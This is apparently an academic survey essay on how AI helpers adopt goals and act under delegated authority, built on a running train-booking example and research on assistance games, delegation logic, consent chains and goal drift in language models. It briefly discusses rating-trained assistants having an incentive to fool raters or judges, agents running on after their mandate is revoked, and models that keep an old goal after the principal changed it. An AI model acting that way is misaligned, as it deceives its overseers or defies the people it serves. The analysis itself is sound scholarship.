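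This is good evidence that an assistance game can work with a huge number of goals, but the setting was favorable. The players saw a transparent blueprint on the screen, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and during training the program could score every block against it. Nobody has such a blueprint for Ana's week. The comparison also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training commercial assistants on people's ratings, because Laidlaw and colleagues thought it would be hard to apply to single moves in the game.

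They did argue that assistance games would improve on it. An assistant that learns from ratings has an incentive to fool the people who rate it, whereas in an assistance game its score depends on what the person really wants. For language models, they sketched a training scheme in which one model plays a person with a written task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. This would weaken the incentive to fool the person, but the assistant might still gain by fooling the judge.

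### Assistants that ask questions in words

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models without further training. Its method, REVOIR, prompts a model to list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates the user's answers to a possible question, estimates how good its next action would be after each answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the user the question only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

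One test used simulated kitchen tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of the users in those examples and 56% of those of new users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than a method that always asked, but only when it had the examples. Without them, the two scored nearly the same, though REVOIR asked one eleventh as many questions.

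REVOIR also took account of whether users could correct a mistake. Suppose Ana can cancel the ticket from the earlier example for a fee worth 1 to her. If the helper buys it and she cancels when it doesn't suit her, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7. Asking first is worth 7 minus the inconvenience of the question, so it is better only if that inconvenience is less than 0.3. In a test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answers, while the other methods asked more. Giving a model more time to reason didn't have this effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at its higher reasoning settings, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues thought it was using the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

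REVOIR also partly addresses the problem of missing goals, because the language model can propose new ones during the conversation, but it can still consider only the goals the model proposes. In the question-answering test, the same model proposed the user's possible meanings, simulated the answers and scored the results, so one misunderstanding could affect all three. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. All the users in these tests were simulated, though human annotators agreed with the simulator about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

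*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes earlier work in which assistants performed better after training with simulators that had learned from real conversations than with simulators that had only been given a prompt. This fits the Minecraft result, although people can surprise an assistant in many more ways by chatting than by placing blocks.

### One helper for several people

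The instruction to have no goals but the person's is incomplete when a helper serves more than one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that watches several people choose among options and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards.

Suppose Ana and Bruno share a helper that books a joint trip. The early train is worth 2 more than the late one to Ana, and the late train is worth 3 more than the early one to Bruno, so the late train is worth 1 more in total. But if Ana behaves as though the early train were worth 4 more to her, the helper will book the early train. She gains 2 and Bruno loses 3. In the two-player game she had no reason to mislead the helper, because it wanted only what she wanted.

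Fickinger and colleagues examined how far the effort of pretending limits such behaviour. Ana may decide it isn't worth spending several weeks on trains she dislikes to make her preference look strong. They also proposed letting people share control of a system, so that it can infer their preferences while serving them jointly.

These measures may make people more honest, but the helper still needs a common scale for Ana's 2 and Bruno's 3. Watching each of them choose trains alone shows which train they prefer and perhaps how consistently, but not whether a bad journey bothers Ana more than Bruno. Somebody has to decide how to compare the two numbers, and if a designer does, the helper follows a rule that came from neither of the people it serves.

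### Does it adopt goals or only calculate them?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot with one fixed objective, to maximise a person's reward. "We don't want the robot to want coffee!" they wrote, meaning that it should not start wanting coffee itself after watching people have it in the morning. It makes coffee only because it believes that the person wants some.

They contrasted this with a robot that adopts the person's reward function as its own. But their own robot does adopt goals in Castelfranchi's sense. It pursues Ana's ticket because it believes she wants it, and it stops once it learns that the meeting is off, because the ticket has lost its value. Since θ cannot change in the formal game, the designer would have to describe Ana as wanting the ticket only while the meeting is on. Getting the ticket would also pass Castelfranchi's double filter, because it serves a goal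 the helper already has.

For Castelfranchi, the helper's fixed objective of serving Ana would not count as adopted, because a designer wrote it in. The ticket is less clear, since nobody wrote that goal in and the helper chose it based on evidence about Ana. The helper can refuse a request if it concludes that the result would be bad for her. Bruno can also refuse because he would rather do something else, which the helper cannot do.

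Such a helper can have goals even if it only calculates, because a calculation can organise an agent's behaviour towards a result, and having a goal requires no more than that. AssistanceZero's search uses an explicit prediction of the finished house. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off and let the trained network choose actions directly, it helped just as well, so its performance alone doesn't show whether it still relied on that prediction. REVOIR is easier to examine because it keeps its guesses about Ana in writing, and she could delete one to see whether its behaviour changes.

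## The view that delegation is a transfer of authority

On the view that delegation is a transfer of authority, an agent acts for a person if that person authorised it and it stays within the limits of that authority, whatever it believes or wants. Suppose Ana's software charges a €400 first-class ticket to the company card, and her employer wants to know who is responsible. The employer would ask who gave the software the card, how much it was allowed to spend and who had agreed to answer for its mistakes. Knowing whether the software had really adopted Ana's goal wouldn't help the employer much. On this view, the answers to the employer's questions also determine whether the software was acting for Ana at all.

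### Responsibility for actions and for results

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, built a formal version of this idea from two kinds of statement, written here in a simplified notation:

S(x, A): agent x is responsible for bringing about the state A

T(x, α): agent x is responsible for the action α being done

For Ana, the state might be that she holds a seat on the 7:10, and the action might be submitting the railway's order form. She can delegate either without mentioning the other. Castelfranchi and Falcone treated the object of delegation as an action paired with its result, which Norman and Reed thought too restrictive. Neither the state nor the action specifies who does the work. Ana can be responsible for the form being submitted because she told her software to submit it.

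Delegation appears when one statement contains another. S(Ana, S(software, ticket)) means that Ana is responsible for the software being responsible for the ticket, and two things follow from it:

S(Ana, S(software, ticket)) → S(software, ticket)

S(Ana, S(software, ticket)) → S(Ana, ticket)

The second line expresses an old legal principle, that whoever acts through another person has acted themselves. "Transfer" is therefore slightly misleading, because Ana keeps her responsibility when the software gains one.

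The logic also assumes that S(x, A) implies A, so an agent is responsible for a result only if the result comes about. If the software fails to book, neither it nor Ana is responsible for a ticket in this sense, because there is no ticket. This is awkward for a theory that should help the employer when something goes wrong. The blame has to rest instead on the commitment that the software took on when Ana gave it the job.

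Time complicates the principle further. In Norman and Reed's example, a psychiatric consultant releases a patient, who then goes home and murders his family. They accept that the consultant is responsible for making the murders possible, but reject a stronger rule that could make him responsible for the murders themselves. Whether he is to blame for making them possible depends on other things, such as what he could have foreseen. By the same reasoning, when Ana hands over the card, she is responsible for making the €400 purchase possible but not for the purchase itself, though her employer might still call her careless.

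The logic is especially useful for prohibitions. If Ana tells her software "no first-class tickets", she could mean three things:

- The software must not buy one itself.
- The software must see to it that nobody buys one for this trip.
- The software must see to it that she doesn't end up with one.

If the software passes the job to a reseller's agent, which buys a first-class seat, the software has obeyed the first instruction and broken the other two. If the railway upgrades her for free, only the third has failed. Most people giving such an order wouldn't stop to choose among the three instructions, and they rarely need to when one helper does all the work.

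Orders to a group raise a similar problem. If Ana tells Bruno and Chiara that one of them must book the room in Milan, and neither does, each can claim it was the other's job. Norman and Reed therefore make each responsible for ensuring that at least one of them books it. Bruno then has to find out whether Chiara has booked it.

### From an order to a responsibility

Norman and Reed describe how an order produces these responsibilities. Suppose Ana tells her software to get the form submitted. If she has authority over the software and both sides know this, her order creates a commitment from the software to her. The software must then satisfy the order "wholeheartedly", a term from the philosopher C. L. Hamblin. At every moment after the order, the software must have at least a partial strategy for carrying out the order and act on that strategy. If it does, Ana is responsible for the software's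 responsibility, and the rules above make them both responsible for the form being submitted.

An order fulfilled by luck does not meet the condition of wholeheartedness. If the software does nothing and Bruno happens to submit the form as a surprise, Ana gets her ticket, but the software has not satisfied her order in the required sense.

This account may still rely on mental states. Ana starts with an intention, and an agent that keeps to a strategy until the job is done looks a lot like an agent with its own intention. A defender can reply that a strategy, as Hamblin defined it, only assigns an action to each possible history of the world, so a program could follow one without believing or wanting anything.

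In *Delegation and mental states*, Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007) had objected to an earlier version of the theory on these grounds. They called delegation "intrinsically an intentional notion" and defined two forms of it by what the delegating agent believes. Delegation is passive when Ana simply counts on Bruno to turn on the heating, as in weak delegation. It is active when she thinks he won't do it unless she acts, and doesn't take it for granted that the room will get warm without him. They proved that she intends him to turn on the heating in the active case and does not in the passive case.

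Norman and Reed conceded that their model had not emphasized this link and that their account of orders only partly repaired the omission. But the two theories seem to me to answer different questions, and each is weak on the question the other answers. Ana's beliefs explain why she relied on Bruno, but not whether he owed her a warm room. That depends on whether she had asked him and he was bound by her request.

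### What a delegation should contain

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) try to turn this kind of thinking into a design for networks of AI agents. They define intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. It must make roles, boundaries and intent clear, and give the parties a way to establish trust. Breaking a task into pieces and sending them out, as many current systems do, does not meet this definition.

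They list five requirements:

- Dynamic assessment. Ana's software should check, before and during the job, whether a reseller's agent has the time, budget and ability to do it, and which other agents it is using.
- Adaptive execution. It should be able to switch to another reseller halfway through.
- Structural transparency. The records should let somebody work out what happened, and whether a failed booking came from incompetence or malice.
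- Scalable market coordination. The arrangement should work across the whole web, with agents bidding for tasks and building up reputations.
- Systemic resilience. Agents should have strict roles and limited permissions, and they shouldn't all depend on the same few models, or one fault could stop everybody's bookings at once.

The design also requires an agent to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. If nobody can, the agent should split the task into smaller ones until each can be checked. This works for a train ticket, which has a date, a time and a price, but less well for a pleasant weekend in Milan, because Ana could have a confirmed hotel and restaurant table and still not enjoy herself. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that tasks like this usually need repeated feedback from a person, which limits how much of the weekend she can hand over.

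All this checking adds overhead, so they suggest that short, predictable and unimportant tasks could skip the procedure. Buying a €20 ticket, for example, probably doesn't require a contract, an auction and a cryptographic receipt.

### Autonomy as the absence of a mandate

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes delegated from autonomous agents by whether anyone has authority over them. This authority takes the form of a mandate, which specifies what an agent may do on a person's behalf and which that person can revoke. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it and autonomous if nobody does. A third form, "symbiotic" agency, is a kind of delegated agency in which the mandate continues beyond a single task and the agent keeps track of the person's situation, as an always-present personal assistant might. Where an agent's goals come from makes no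 difference to the classification.

Luck and d'Inverno's definition of autonomy gives the opposite result to Ferreira's for a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Under Luck and d'Inverno's definition, the program is an agent but not an autonomous one, because its designers gave it the goal of winning and it has no motivations from which to generate other goals. Ferreira classes game-playing agents of this kind as autonomous because they don't act on behalf of a principal.

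If Ana revokes her software's mandate but nobody switches it off, and it goes on looking for cheap seats to Milan, it becomes autonomous under the mandate definition, although nothing inside it has changed. This is a sensible result for someone who wants to know whom to contact about a program, though Luck and d'Inverno would find it strange. A program that keeps running when no principal has authority over it is a problem whether or not it sets its own goals.

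Ferreira's answer is to call the owner. An agent's owner keeps it running, directly or through an operator, and can shut it down. The holder of a mandate is entitled to have the agent act for them. A software company might own Ana's agent while she holds the mandate. The agent answers to her until the mandate ends, when the company becomes responsible for it.

Another approach grades autonomy by how much of the work is left to the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, adapted these and similar scales to show the stage at which the agent takes over the main responsibility:

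| Level | Where the agent takes over | Ana's trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out tasks | She lists every step, and the agent performs them |
| 2 | Forming tasks | She asks for a ticket and a hotel, and the agent works out the steps |
| 3 | Dividing up the goal | She asks to be in Milan on Friday, and the agent decides what that requires |
| 4 and 5 | Interpreting the goal | She mentions the meeting, and the agent works out what she needs |

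The person still owns the goal at every level, so even a level 5 agent need not be autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's standard or Ferreira's.

Trumpler and colleagues also separate autonomy from authority. Authority determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy is how independently it makes them in practice. If Ana allows her software to spend up to €200 but it still asks her about every ticket, it has a lot of authority and little autonomy. Her employer should worry about the opposite case, in which an agent acts without asking and without permission.

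### What gets lost when a helper delegates

Ana's software may hand part of the job to another agent, which may do the same. In Norman and Reed's logic, each agent that passes on the job stays responsible for it, and so does Ana. If she wants the software to do the booking itself, she can add to her order the condition that it must not make anyone else responsible for the booking. If a colleague's assistant is already booking her a seat for reasons of its own, Ana's software hasn't disobeyed her, because it didn't make that assistant responsible.

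The logic assumes that conditions like this reach everyone they should. Suppose Ana wants only a refundable ticket. She tells her assistant, which instructs a travel agent, which instructs a rail agent, which instructs a reseller's agent, which instructs a payment agent. If each hand-over preserves the restriction with a probability of 0.95, the probability that it survives all five is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

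Almost a quarter of the time, the requirement that the ticket be refundable doesn't reach the payment agent. If Ana has three restrictions, and each is lost or kept independently, all three reach it only about 46% of the time. The figure of 0.95 is invented, and real losses may not be independent. An agent that shortens its instructions might drop all three restrictions at once, which would raise the chance that all three arrive above 46%, but never above 77%.

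Agents that are too obliging make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They think current AI systems comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter, so each agent in a long chain may pass on a slightly wrong instruction that any of them could have questioned. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge. They also warn against asking people to confirm too often, because people who get too many requests will start approving them unread.

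In their arrangement, liability follows the chain of contracts. If the reseller's agent makes a costly mistake, Ana's side claims against the agent it dealt with directly, which can then claim against the next one down. This helps her employer more than the logic does, because the logic makes everybody responsible without dividing the cost among them. To keep responsibility from being diluted over a long chain, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. A program can pay only if somebody has put up the money, so they also suggest that agents leave a deposit until their work has passed its checks.

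*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) examines a similar loss among robots. A patient agrees to let a robot nurse help with "daily care". The nurse asks a pharmacy robot for the patient's medicine, and the pharmacy robot asks a bedside robot to give it to the patient. Three hours later, the bedside robot is about to give the medicine without knowing what the patient agreed to or on what conditions. The patient might also have changed their mind.

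Haklidir proposed scoring the risk from 0 to 1 on four counts: how irreversible the action is, how much time has passed, how long the chain is and how vague the original consent was. The medicine rates 0.6 for irreversibility, 0.375 for time, 0.6 for the length of the chain and 0.3 for vagueness. With irreversibility weighted at 0.4 and the others at 0.2 each, its total is

0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495

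This is above the example's threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask the patient again. Moving a pillow would score 0.215, so the robot could go ahead.

These numbers only illustrate the method. If the threshold were 0.5, the patient would get the medicine without being asked. Haklidir acknowledges that finding the right weights and threshold requires empirical work. Adding the four scores also lets a good score offset a bad one. For example, a completely irreversible action would score only 0.4 if the consent were fresh, clear and direct. To handle this case, Haklidir requires the robot to ask a person before any highly irreversible action, whatever its total score.

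The proposal's default may be more useful than its score. It bars a robot from passing on the patient's consent unless the patient has explicitly allowed it. Ana would then have to permit further delegation, whereas in Norman and Reed's logic she has to remember to forbid it.

Haklidir argues that robots need their own treatment because physical actions often can't be undone. But robots differ from software agents only in degree here, since Tomašev and colleagues also count financial trades, deleted databases and sent emails as irreversible. Buying a non-refundable ticket is another example.

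### Trust as a reason to delegate

For Falcone and Castelfranchi, Ana's decision to rely on a particular helper rests on trust, which includes her beliefs that it can do the job and will do it. Tomašev and colleagues define trust similarly, as a degree of belief that an agent can do a task within stated limits and in line with what the person meant. They distinguish trust from reputation, the public record of what the agent has done. A booking agent could build an excellent reputation by accepting only simple trips, but Ana would be wrong to trust it with a complicated one.

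Trust isn't necessary for delegation. Norman and Reed point out that a teacher may reasonably set students a task that she doesn't believe they can complete. The students are still responsible for attempting it, so she can transfer responsibility without the belief in their ability that Falcone and Castelfranchi require. But the teacher wants her students to learn, and for someone like Ana, who needs the result itself, trust is surely the normal reason to delegate.

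According to Haklidir, a study of 373 participants by Cantucci and colleagues found that people's trust-based decisions to delegate tasks to a robot depended mainly on its competence. Haklidir saw a danger in this, because people may hand over authority to a robot that performs well without considering what they have consented to. Ana's software might find cheap seats so reliably that she also gives it access to her email. Although its skill at booking is a reason to let it book, that skill is very little evidence of what it would do with her inbox.

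Tomašev and colleagues would deliberately tie an agent's authority to how much it is trusted. A new agent would have a low spending cap and close supervision, and one with a good record would get more freedom. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped, it would lose its permissions, and so would any agents it had passed them to. This is better than Ana's habit of trusting whatever worked last time, but it still depends on past performance being a good guide to how the agent will do on the next task.

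### Whether an agent has to understand its limits

A critic can accept all these rules and still doubt that they control what an agent does. Ana's mandate may limit fares to €80 and forbid further delegation, but a language model might misread the limit, forget it during a long task or decide that this trip is an exception. Ferreira concedes much of this. An agent has to translate its mandate into intentions and priorities before it can act, and the translation may be inexact even if the agent isn't trying to cheat.

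The usual reply is that the agent's understanding needn't be the only safeguard. Ferreira argues that an agent which may be faulty or compromised cannot be the sole authority over its own limits, and wants external controls that it cannot bypass. If the bank declines any payment above €80, the limit holds even if the software misinterprets it. Tomašev and colleagues apply the same principle to chains of delegation, arguing that each agent should pass on only the permissions needed for the part of the job it delegates. The payment agent at the end of the chain then couldn't spend more than €80, even if every message about the limit were lost. For any restriction that a computer can enforce, this greatly weakens the argument based on the arithmetic of the five hand-overs.

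Many restrictions can't be checked by external controls. A bank can check a ticket's price, but not whether the ticket is "reasonable for a short meeting". External controls also fail when an agent uses a valid permission for the wrong purpose, which computer scientists call the confused deputy problem. If Ana's software has permission to update her bank details, the thief can divert her refunds without breaking any limit. Only a better understanding of what she wants would stop the software from helping him.

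## Can goals be taken on automatically?

A booking agent built to Castelfranchi's design looks for a seat only after checking that getting Ana's ticket would serve a goal it already has. A simpler program starts looking as soon as it reads her message. Both programs then work towards getting the ticket, so both have the goal. Theorists disagree about whether the simpler program has adopted the goal from Ana, because it never decided to.

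Castelfranchi's account supports either answer. His formula for adoption requires only that an agent has a goal relative to its belief that someone else has it, and contains no term for a decision. But in the lecture that presents the formula, he added that the agent "decides" to take the goal over. In Luck and d'Inverno's model, an autonomous agent must compare another's goal with its alternatives, but a cup can adopt a goal without deciding anything.

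### Adoption by rule

Many agent programs take on goals by rule. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, designed a language for belief-desire-intention agents. It allows rules like this one for a cleaning robot, in simplified notation:

RoomDirty and not Busy → Goal(room is clean, clean it, HasWork)

If the robot believes that the room is dirty and that it has nothing else to do, it may take on the goal of a clean room. It first checks that it has a relevant plan, then tries its cleaning plans until the room is clean or it has other work. The check covers what the robot can do, but the rule doesn't require it to consider whether a clean room is worth the effort.

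Sardina and Padgham use "adopt" for gaining a goal from any source, including a dirty floor. But a designer could use the same kind of rule to satisfy Castelfranchi's formula:

Ana wants the ticket → Goal(Ana holds the ticket, book it, Ana no longer wants it)

The program would take on the goal and drop it as its belief about Ana changed, without ever making a decision.

An agent can also refuse goals automatically. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, observed that agents in the usual models adopt goals as ordered. They wanted agents to react more like people, so they borrowed a model from family therapy. In their example, Fred would like to play cards or watch a film, and Barney suggests a film or tea in the garden. They could also go out. The options fall into four groups: those from Fred alone (cards), from Barney alone (tea),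 from both (a film) and from neither (going out). Fred's "relational style" determines whether he keeps or drops each group, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible styles. If he accepts whatever Barney proposes, he ends up wanting a film or tea, but if he is contrary, he wants only what Barney didn't propose, which is cards or an evening out.

In both cases the result depends on who proposed what, not on how much Fred likes tea. Booking software that turned down requests this way would be no closer to deciding than software that accepted them all.

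### From a function to an intention

The title of Castelfranchi and Falcone's 2003 chapter, *From Automaticity to Autonomy*, describes a path that Castelfranchi later divided into four distinct mechanisms by which behaviour can serve an end (*Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, 2022).

The least demanding way to serve a goal is to have a function, as in functional cooperation, where a behaviour persists because of one of its effects. If a railway keeps a booking script running because it sells tickets, the script serves a purpose that is not written in its code.

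An "anticipatory classifier" adds an expectation:

condition → action + expected result

A driver who brakes without thinking expects the car to slow down. If it does, the link between the situation and the action grows stronger, and if it doesn't, she notices something is wrong. But the situation triggers the action, and the expected result only confirms it afterwards. Castelfranchi used this mechanism to explain why the rewarded behaviour that the psychologist B. F. Skinner studied looks intentional.

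An agent that represents a goal starts from the intended result, compares it with the world, and looks for an action only if the two differ. If the goal is for Ana to have a ticket and she already has one, this agent does nothing, whereas an agent that merely reacts to her message fills in the form anyway.

In the belief-desire-intention model, an intention is a goal that the agent has chosen over others and committed to. Castelfranchi added that the agent must believe it can reach the goal through its own action. An intention can come from a duty as well as from a desire.

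Deliberate and automatic mechanisms work together. A deliberate action is made up of movements that nobody decides on, such as bending the fingers round a door handle. Repetition can also turn an intention into a routine. A learner decides to stop at a red light, while an experienced driver stops without deciding to. If an ambulance sounds its siren behind her, she has to think about it again.

Help can become a routine too. Suppose a human assistant has booked Ana on the 7:10 every Friday for a year, and he books it again while she is on holiday. He adopted her goal at first, but now the day of the week triggers the booking. Castelfranchi criticised psychologists for inferring a conscious or unconscious intention from any behaviour with a clear purpose, and this example shows why that inference is risky.

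### How a desire becomes an intention

Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007), in *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, analysed the beliefs that lead from a desire to an intention. In slides for a talk of the same name, Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) set out four stages:

| Stage | What the agent's beliefs do | Ana's software |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Trigger the goal, or meet a condition attached to it | It reads that she has to be in Milan on Friday |
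| Evaluation | Rule out goals that are impossible, already achieved or about to be achieved anyway | It has no sign that a colleague has booked her seat |
| Deliberation | Rule out goals that cost too much or conflict with a preferred goal | The fare is within her employer's limit |
| Checking | Hold back goals that the agent lacks the skill or conditions to pursue now | It has a payment card and the website is working |

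A goal that has passed activation is a desire, and one that has passed deliberation is a chosen goal. Bratman had treated intention as a basic state of mind alongside belief and desire. Paglieri and Castelfranchi instead built it from simpler parts:

intention that p = chosen goal that p + chosen goal of doing A + belief that doing A is a means to p

For example, p might be that Ana is in Milan, and A might be taking the 7:10 train. An intention therefore contains both a result and an action. *Intentions in the Light of Goals* links this structure to two kinds of failure. For Ana, these would presumably be missing the train and catching it but not reaching Milan.

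This theory's definitions allow an agent to take on a goal with little thought. A goal passes evaluation if the agent has no belief that it is impossible, already achieved or about to be achieved anyway. It passes deliberation if the agent has no belief that it would take too many resources or conflict with something else. An agent that has never considered these questions has no such beliefs, so the goal passes both stages. The theory also allows a belief to activate a goal through a ready-made association.

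Suppose Ana's software knows how to book and has no other goals and no fare limit. Her message could then produce an intention without any weighing, because under the theory's definitions an agent has to weigh a goal only when it believes something counts against that goal.

The beliefs can also grow stronger without much thought. Castelfranchi argued in 2022 that a successful action reinforces the assumptions behind it, including those the agent never examined. If Ana's software has acted on a hundred messages from one address without trouble, its assumption that the address is hers may strengthen even though nobody has checked it. This weakens the double filter, which relies on the agent testing each belief before accepting it.

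Paglieri and Castelfranchi left several problems open. The stages might run in parallel or in another order, since people often plan before they choose. An emotion might also activate a goal without any belief.

### Habits in rats and people

Psychologists test whether a represented goal controls a behaviour by making the result less attractive and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then put some of the rats off the pellets by making them ill after they ate some. They then gave the rats the lever again but delivered no pellets, so that the rats couldn't learn anything new from pressing. The rats that had been put off the pellets pressed less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the pellets and not just because the lever was there.

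In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less once they disliked the pellets. After 500, rats that disliked the pellets pressed about as much as rats that still liked them. The extra training had apparently turned the action into a habit.

The evidence in people is less consistent. In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009), people pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that failed to induce habits by overtraining.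 *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered study in four laboratories, found no overall effect of the amount of training.

People may still form habits that this test misses. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols over several days, then changed some of the pairings. When people had to respond very quickly, they often pressed the old key, but with a little more time they pressed the right one. Practice had made the old response automatic, but people could override it before pressing a key.

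None of these experiments involved helping anyone, but they suggest that we can test a helper by changing what the principal wants and seeing whether the helper acts differently. The assistant who books the 7:10 while Ana is on holiday fails this test.

### Helping infants and contagious goals

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months, who have had little time to acquire habits of helping, on ten tasks. In one, an adult hanging up washing dropped a clothes peg and reached for it without success. He looked only at the peg for the first ten seconds, then also at the child, and after 20 seconds he described the problem aloud. In the control version, he threw the peg down on purpose. He never directly asked for help, and the infants got no reward or praise.

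Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of their helpful acts came in the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or spoken. In six of the ten tasks, infants performed the helpful action significantly more often when the adult had a problem than in the control version, so they were responding to what the adult was trying to do and not just to the objects.

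This is good evidence that a very young child can act on another person's goal without a request or a bargain. It also makes altruistic adoption look less rare than Castelfranchi thought, at least when helping takes little effort. It doesn't show that the infants made no decision, because five seconds is plenty of time for a simple one. Warneken and Tomasello also didn't test whether an infant on the way to the peg would stop if the adult lost interest in it.

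*Goal Contagion* (Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin, 2004) made the bolder claim that people automatically take on goals they see in other people's behaviour. In one of its six studies, participants read about a student who planned to do either paid or voluntary work. They then did a computer task, knowing that if they had time left they could do another for money. Those who had read about paid work hurried more, especially if they needed money.

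If this happens generally, it threatens both kinds of independence that Castelfranchi distinguished in 1995, autonomy from stimuli and autonomy from other agents. But later evidence suggests the effect is small. *Do Behavioral Observations Make People Catch the Goal?* (Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues, 2021) combined 48 effects from published studies, unpublished studies and registered reports, with 4,751 participants. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations. After one correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it fell to 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.32.

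Suppose we pick at random one person who saw the goal and one who didn't. If scores follow a bell curve, the one who saw the goal will show more of the goal-related behaviour about 58% of the time for an effect of 0.30 and about 54% for an effect of 0.15, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Even the original studies do not describe a purely automatic process. Aarts and colleagues found that people did not take on a goal when they saw someone pursue it in an unacceptable way, so they must have evaluated what they saw, perhaps very quickly.

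Goal contagion also differs from goal adoption. A reader who catches the student's goal wants money for herself. She hasn't taken on the goal that he should have money, and she would have no reason to give up her plans if he gave up his. Even a large effect, then, wouldn't be evidence that people automatically work for one another.

### Language models under pressure

Language models follow so many instructions that they seem to adopt goals automatically. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly models hold these goals by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, gave the model the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. For 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails containing arguments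 for the other goal, but no direct orders to switch.

The researchers called any movement away from the assigned goal "goal drift". They measured it as the drop in the share of its budget that a model put into the right stocks when it was under pressure. If the share fell from 80% without pressure to 60% with it, the drift was 0.2.

When the system prompt simply stated the goal, the models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the model's one and only goal.

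In a second test, the models had to seek profit first, to help them reduce emissions later, and then switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the text in the models' context. Replacing the profit-seeking quarters with filler text of the same length mostly reduced the drift, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, somewhat like acting from habit. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically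 significant.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with GPT-4o mini and seven newer models or versions of models. Their score was

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

If 70% of the budget is in the right stocks and 30% is in the wrong ones, the drift is 0.3. Over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit, drift stayed at or very near zero for every model except GPT-4o mini.

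The results were different when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

Some of the drift probably happened because the goal was stated unclearly and the agent misunderstood it. GPT-5-mini did worse when the prompt didn't mention that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

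Another experiment by Menon and colleagues most resembles the case of Ana's cancelled meeting. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions and ran ten more quarters in which the emails contained arguments for profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Sonnet 4.5 usually switched if it could reason first. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 consistently stayed with profit, as did Qwen3-235B.

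The researchers had replaced the original instructions without announcing the change, so the model's record appeared to show 15 quarters of work against its instructions. Qwen3 and the standard Sonnet may have missed the new goal or chosen to continue as before. Either way, they did not pursue what the principal now wanted, so their behaviour fails the condition that an adopted goal lasts only as long as the other agent has it.

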